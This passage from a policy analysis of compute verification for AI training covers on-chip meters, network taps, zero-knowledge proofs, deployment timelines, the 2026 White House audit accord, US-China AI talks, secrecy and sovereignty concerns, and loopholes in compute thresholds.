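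If every segment passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 1% of them were false. The auditor would also have the settings of the run it had tested, and could use them to calculate the legal figure. Suppose the auditor saw from the settings that the model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. At that length, the developer's simple formula leaves out about 7% of the computation. The correct total would be about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission after all. Chip-hour records couldn't have settled this, because the correction is smaller than their margin of error.

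The contract has to specify who runs the trusted facility, who pays if weights leak from it, and how many mismatches to accept as hardware faults. For a domestic audit, the facility could be an isolated set of machines in the developer's own building, as long as the auditor controls them. A foreign government would probably not accept that arrangement.

### Evidence from chips and networks

Repeated samples confirm the declared run but don't show what else the chips did. If signed meters on the 10,000 chips recorded 2.0 × 10^25 operations, the auditor would have to explain nearly half of those operations. Recomputed activations might account for some, and a second, undeclared run for the rest. Network taps would address the same problem by recording the data that entered and left. This step provides evidence that the account of these chips is complete, and in the strongest designs the verifier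 doesn't have to trust the operator or the manufacturer.

It is also by far the most expensive step. At $30,000 per chip, the cluster's accelerators cost $300 million. Cankaya wants the taps and evaluation equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware, and ideally less than 1%, which would be $30 million or $3 million for this cluster. The operator would spread that cost over every run on the cluster. Location checks would be much cheaper. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

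Manufacturers have to offer on-chip meters before a regulator can order developers to use them. Governments could make meters a condition of sale, or buy only metered chips for public data centres. Rival governments would need a treaty that lets each side inspect the equipment.

### How long each route would take

The published estimates cover different amounts of work.

| Route | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
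|---|---|---|
| On-chip meters | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 years | Development, then wide deployment |
| Custom chips for verification | 6 to 10 years | Everything from specification to installation across a cluster |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 36 months | A deployable proof of concept for dense pre-training |
| Network taps on existing hardware | Weeks or months | A target for installing finished equipment |

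The estimate for on-chip meters comes from Aarne and colleagues. Its two parts total 5.5 to 8 years, which Ansari rounds to "6-8+". Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the range for custom chips to show why they prefer proofs that run on existing chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs and on-chip metering would take about equally long to develop. The zero-knowledge route looks two to five years faster because its 36-month estimate doesn't include wide deployment. Its advantage would come later, because operators wouldn't have to replace their accelerators. They would still need outside evidence of network traffic, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that early users rely on network cards with signed firmware. These cards suit existing clusters but offer less protection against a compromised supply chain. Network taps owned by the auditor would replace them once a standard exists.

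The retrofit target is the shortest but the hardest to compare with the others, because nobody has estimated how long the complete system would take to develop and test.

Ansari argues that there is also a deadline. Governments can demand changes to chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and Ansari expects this advantage to fade at some point between about 2032 and 2036. If work on meters began in January 2027, they would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is after Ansari's pessimistic date but before the optimistic one. Both of Ansari's dates are rough judgements, but a government that wants meters probably can't postpone the research for long.

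Training runs may also grow much larger in the meantime. Ansari cites a historical doubling time of about six months for the compute used in leading runs. If that continued for 5.5 years, which is far from certain, the largest runs would use about 2,000 times as much compute by the time the meters were common.

### Which methods suit which setting

Ansari compares 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement across four settings.

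| Setting | Methods that fit best | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, customer identity checks, workload classification, attestation from protected hardware, compute licences | Little reach over foreign data centres or developers' own hardware |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, attestation, companies' internal licensing policies, refusal of service by cloud companies | Nothing that needs new hardware or coordination among companies |
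| Agreement between two states | Location checks, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Each state has to accept the other's leverage |
| Treaty with an inspection body | On-chip meters, re-execution of training, FlexHEG, inspections, hardware off-switches, supply-chain controls | Most of these methods are immature |

A domestic regulator can compel companies to cooperate, so it can use tools that a determined state could defeat. A treaty body would need stronger tools, and most of these have not yet been developed. Physical inspection is an exception because it requires no new technology, but inspectors can't watch every site continuously.

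Ansari would start the system with domestic rules, then add agreements between pairs of states, and then a treaty. Nuclear arms control developed in roughly this order. For domestic rules, Ansari suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review each other's compliance. This would help when a developer splits a training run among cloud companies in several countries.

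Ansari's classification counts attestation among the domestic tools that are ready or nearly ready, but Ansari elsewhere rates it as needing more research before a regulator could rely on it for AI accelerators. The classification also omits network taps, which would belong in the treaty setting and might be ready sooner than on-chip meters.

Ansari advises legislators to fund research on immature methods without writing laws that assume those methods exist, because a duty that nobody can enforce damages the regulator's credibility. Governments could already agree on standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security.

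### What existing audits cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest audit commitment in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and an internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The controls concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not compute.

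The administration and the companies have since met and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* places the meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day.

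The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications, independence standards or test methods for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Even so, the auditor will already have access to the company, and the company could add compute logs to the audit by amending a contract. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, and legislators could then include compute.

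State laws may lead to more audits. Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028, and California plans a registry of auditors. Neither measure is known to cover training compute.

Federal policy has moved towards selecting models by their test results. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe these duties in detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and none of the duties involves a compute figure.

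### Talks between the United States and China

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed later that month to a separate dialogue that would meet by November.

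The agenda for AI talks between the United States and China doesn't include checking each other's training runs. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination on safety (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

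Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect incident notices rather than comprehensive rules. One of them, technology analyst Paul Triolo, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents to share. A compute agreement would need similar preparation, because neither government can exchange reliable declarations until its own developers measure compute the same way and report it.

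An article in War on the Rocks outlines a modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it, but neither would have to limit its runs. A joint secretariat would compare signed records of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access if they didn't match. Both sides would benefit from fewer surprises. The agreement would fail if one side expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, because the leader would then have little reason to give any warning.

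### Paying for the research

Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, name verification as one of seven areas in which the US government should prepare for AI that automates AI research. They want faster development of technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. They say each recommendation should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never materialise. Research on verification meets that test reasonably well, since it doesn't commit a government to any agreement. Ansari would prioritise on-chip meters, proofs of training, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences.

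Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools must exist before negotiations begin. They contrast nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspection systems, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without one. But technology alone may not be enough. According to War on the Rocks, efforts to add verification to that convention failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

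### Secrets and the cost of assurance

Companies and governments both object that auditors would learn too much. War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as an example of this problem. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use them for espionage. The two sides signed a treaty that year that did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

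The article argues that the same difficulty would be self-reinforcing in AI. Stronger monitoring exposes more secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but also draw conclusions from harmless data. Domestic opponents can then cite the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

Even signed daily totals from the hypothetical cluster would show a rival when the run started, when it stopped and how often the chips failed. A rival who combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment deliveries might learn a company's schedule or how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power. A government also has to consider what better software might extract from the same data in ten years.

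The War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as a design requirement, meaning that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's design comes close to this in theory, because the prover keeps the traffic and can check every hash that leaves. A verifier could also request less information, such as a yes or no on whether a run stayed below the threshold, instead of a total. But nobody has tested such a system against a state, and the article treats its success in that setting as conjecture.

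Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle in domestic audits. A company can sue an auditor for a leak, and the early steps reveal little about a model's design. Re-execution is the most sensitive step because it puts the weights and data in one place outside the developer's control. A regulator could reserve re-execution for runs close to a threshold and for developers whose records conflict.

### Sovereignty, surveillance and control of chips

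Some of the proposed hardware could be used to switch chips off as well as to take measurements, because a chip that needs a regular licence to keep working will stop if the issuer withholds it. Ansari expects states that import chips to reject giving this power to the few countries that produce them, above all the United States. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the states they inspect and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

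One answer is to separate measurement from control, since a meter can record usage and sign the record without being able to stop the chip. For functions that restrict use, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring approval from several governments. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, including what happens when one of the governments doesn't respond.

Surveillance also worries people within a country. A corrupt or oppressive government could use a chip registry to find and punish its opponents, and large AI companies could use costly audits to keep out smaller competitors. High thresholds reduce both risks. Erben and colleagues recommend covering only the ten to twenty most advanced models, which would exempt universities and ordinary businesses from training audits. Thresholds offer less protection from registries and customer checks, which have to include many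 people who never train a large model.

Governments could also weaken their control over chips by using it. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls encourage the rival to develop its own chips faster. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, although he thought it was many years behind. A verification system that relied on American chips would cover less of China's computing as Chinese chips replaced them. Network taps would be less affected because they don't depend on who made the accelerators.

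### Data centres abroad

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU inspectors can't simply enter most of them. But the Commission has some leverage over a company that wants to sell its model in the EU. It could require the company to supply evidence such as cloud records, commitments and access for an independent auditor, wherever the training took place. The Commission then wouldn't need to enforce European law against a foreign cloud company.

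The host country could still forbid the company to hand over the records, for example on national security grounds. Mutual recognition, in which each government accepts audits that meet a common standard, would help. Audit requirements would still not apply to a model that a foreign company uses only internally, just as the AI Act largely does not now.

### Whether compute is worth auditing

A more basic objection is that even an accurate compute figure may not help a regulator much in judging how dangerous a model is. Ansari quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training but can change what a model does.

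Erben and colleagues accept much of this but know of no better measure available before a model exists. Besides checking compute against a threshold, auditors can use the same logs, commitments and repeated samples to show which data a developer used, whether a model descends from an approved one, or whether a cluster was training at all. Records of how a model was made would therefore remain valuable even if legislators replaced compute thresholds with benchmark tests, although precise operation counts would become much less useful.

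Ansari considers Mueller's argument the most sceptical in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, and that a government could police it only by controlling computing in general. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The hypothetical model is eleven times larger, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest training runs. If they can, audits of large data centres would cover a shrinking share of the training that matters.

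Loopholes in the definition of training compute are a problem even if the measurement is perfect. Ansari describes a case from Pistillo and Villalobos in which a developer trains a large model with compute above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model for sale. The EU lets the developer leave the large model's training out of the smaller one's total. An auditor could check every chip-hour, rerun every training segment and correctly confirm a figure below the threshold, even though much of the smaller model's ability came from a training run above it. Only a change in the counting rules would bring that compute into the total.
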